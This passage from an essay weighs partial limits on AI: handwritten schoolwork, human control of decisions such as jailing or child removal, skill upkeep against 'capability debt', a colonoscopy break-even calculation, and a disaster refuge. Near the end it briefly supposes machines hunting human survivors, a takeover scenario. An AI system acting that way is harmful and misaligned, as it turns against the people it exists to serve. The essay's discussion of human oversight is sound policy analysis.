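If she refuses only the last two uses, she gains $3,500. In general, choosing use by use is at least as good as refusing everything, as long as the value of each use doesn't depend on what she decides about the others. In practice the uses are connected. A phone that answers medical questions will also answer questions about a marriage, and late at night it may be hard to ask only the medical ones. Some people find one firm rule easier to keep, and they may value living among others who keep it too.

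Schools are a good place for a partial ban. Pupils who write essays by hand in the classroom have to do their own thinking, and since the whole class follows the same rule, nobody falls behind a classmate who cheats. Homework would be harder to protect, so teachers might have to stop grading it. If the ban didn't work, the school could change it the following September. Parents who wanted a stricter ban could choose a school without AI for the early years and one that taught its use later, which would also make leaving school less of a shock.

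Keeping AI out of public offices is a different case, because the main benefit may go to people who never work there. If judges, police officers and tax officials remain human, the government still needs people who can refuse an unjust order. Kulveit and colleagues propose compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, among other remedies, but they expect such rules to be stopgaps because people will try harder to get round a rule the more money it costs. A town might therefore do better to keep a few important decisions under human control, such as whether to jail someone or take a child into care, than to keep AI out of every office.

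Vital services could use AI day to day while keeping people able to take over. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) uses the term "capability debt" for what builds up when an organisation saves money by letting its people's skills decline. Losing a skill isn't always a problem, and Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who stop navigating by the stars once they have GPS. But the U.S. Naval Academy resumed teaching star navigation in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable GPS.

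The cost of staying in practice can be compared with the cost of being caught without it. Take a clinic that does 100 colonoscopies a week and finds adenomas in 30 patients with AI. Without AI, its doctors find them in 28 patients if they are in practice and in 22 if they aren't. (The last two figures are close to the rates that Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues found; the first is invented.) If the doctors need four weeks a year without AI to stay in practice, the clinic misses eight patients' adenomas as a result. Each week that the AI is out of service, practised doctors find six more than unpractised ones would. The practice pays for itself if the AI fails for more than

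$$\frac{4 \times 2}{6} \approx 1.3 \text{ weeks}$$

a year. Few hospitals would put up with a system that failed so often, and most colonoscopies can wait a week anyway. Backups make more sense for work that can't wait, such as emergency surgery, air traffic control and running a water supply, where even one day without skilled people could kill.

A refuge would be a more extreme backup, a place that keeps a small group of people alive if a catastrophe kills everyone else. It would need its own food and power and a strict quarantine, with newcomers waiting in a separate building until it was clear that they weren't infected. If 1,000 people lived there for three months at a time, it would need 4,000 volunteers a year. The group would also need to know how to farm, deliver babies and repair machines. By Henrich's equation, 1,000 learners are too few to maintain the hardest skills, though good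 manuals would help. A refuge couldn't protect anyone from machines that searched for survivors. It wouldn't have to ban AI, and residents might find a model on their own computers useful for instructions such as how to set a broken leg.
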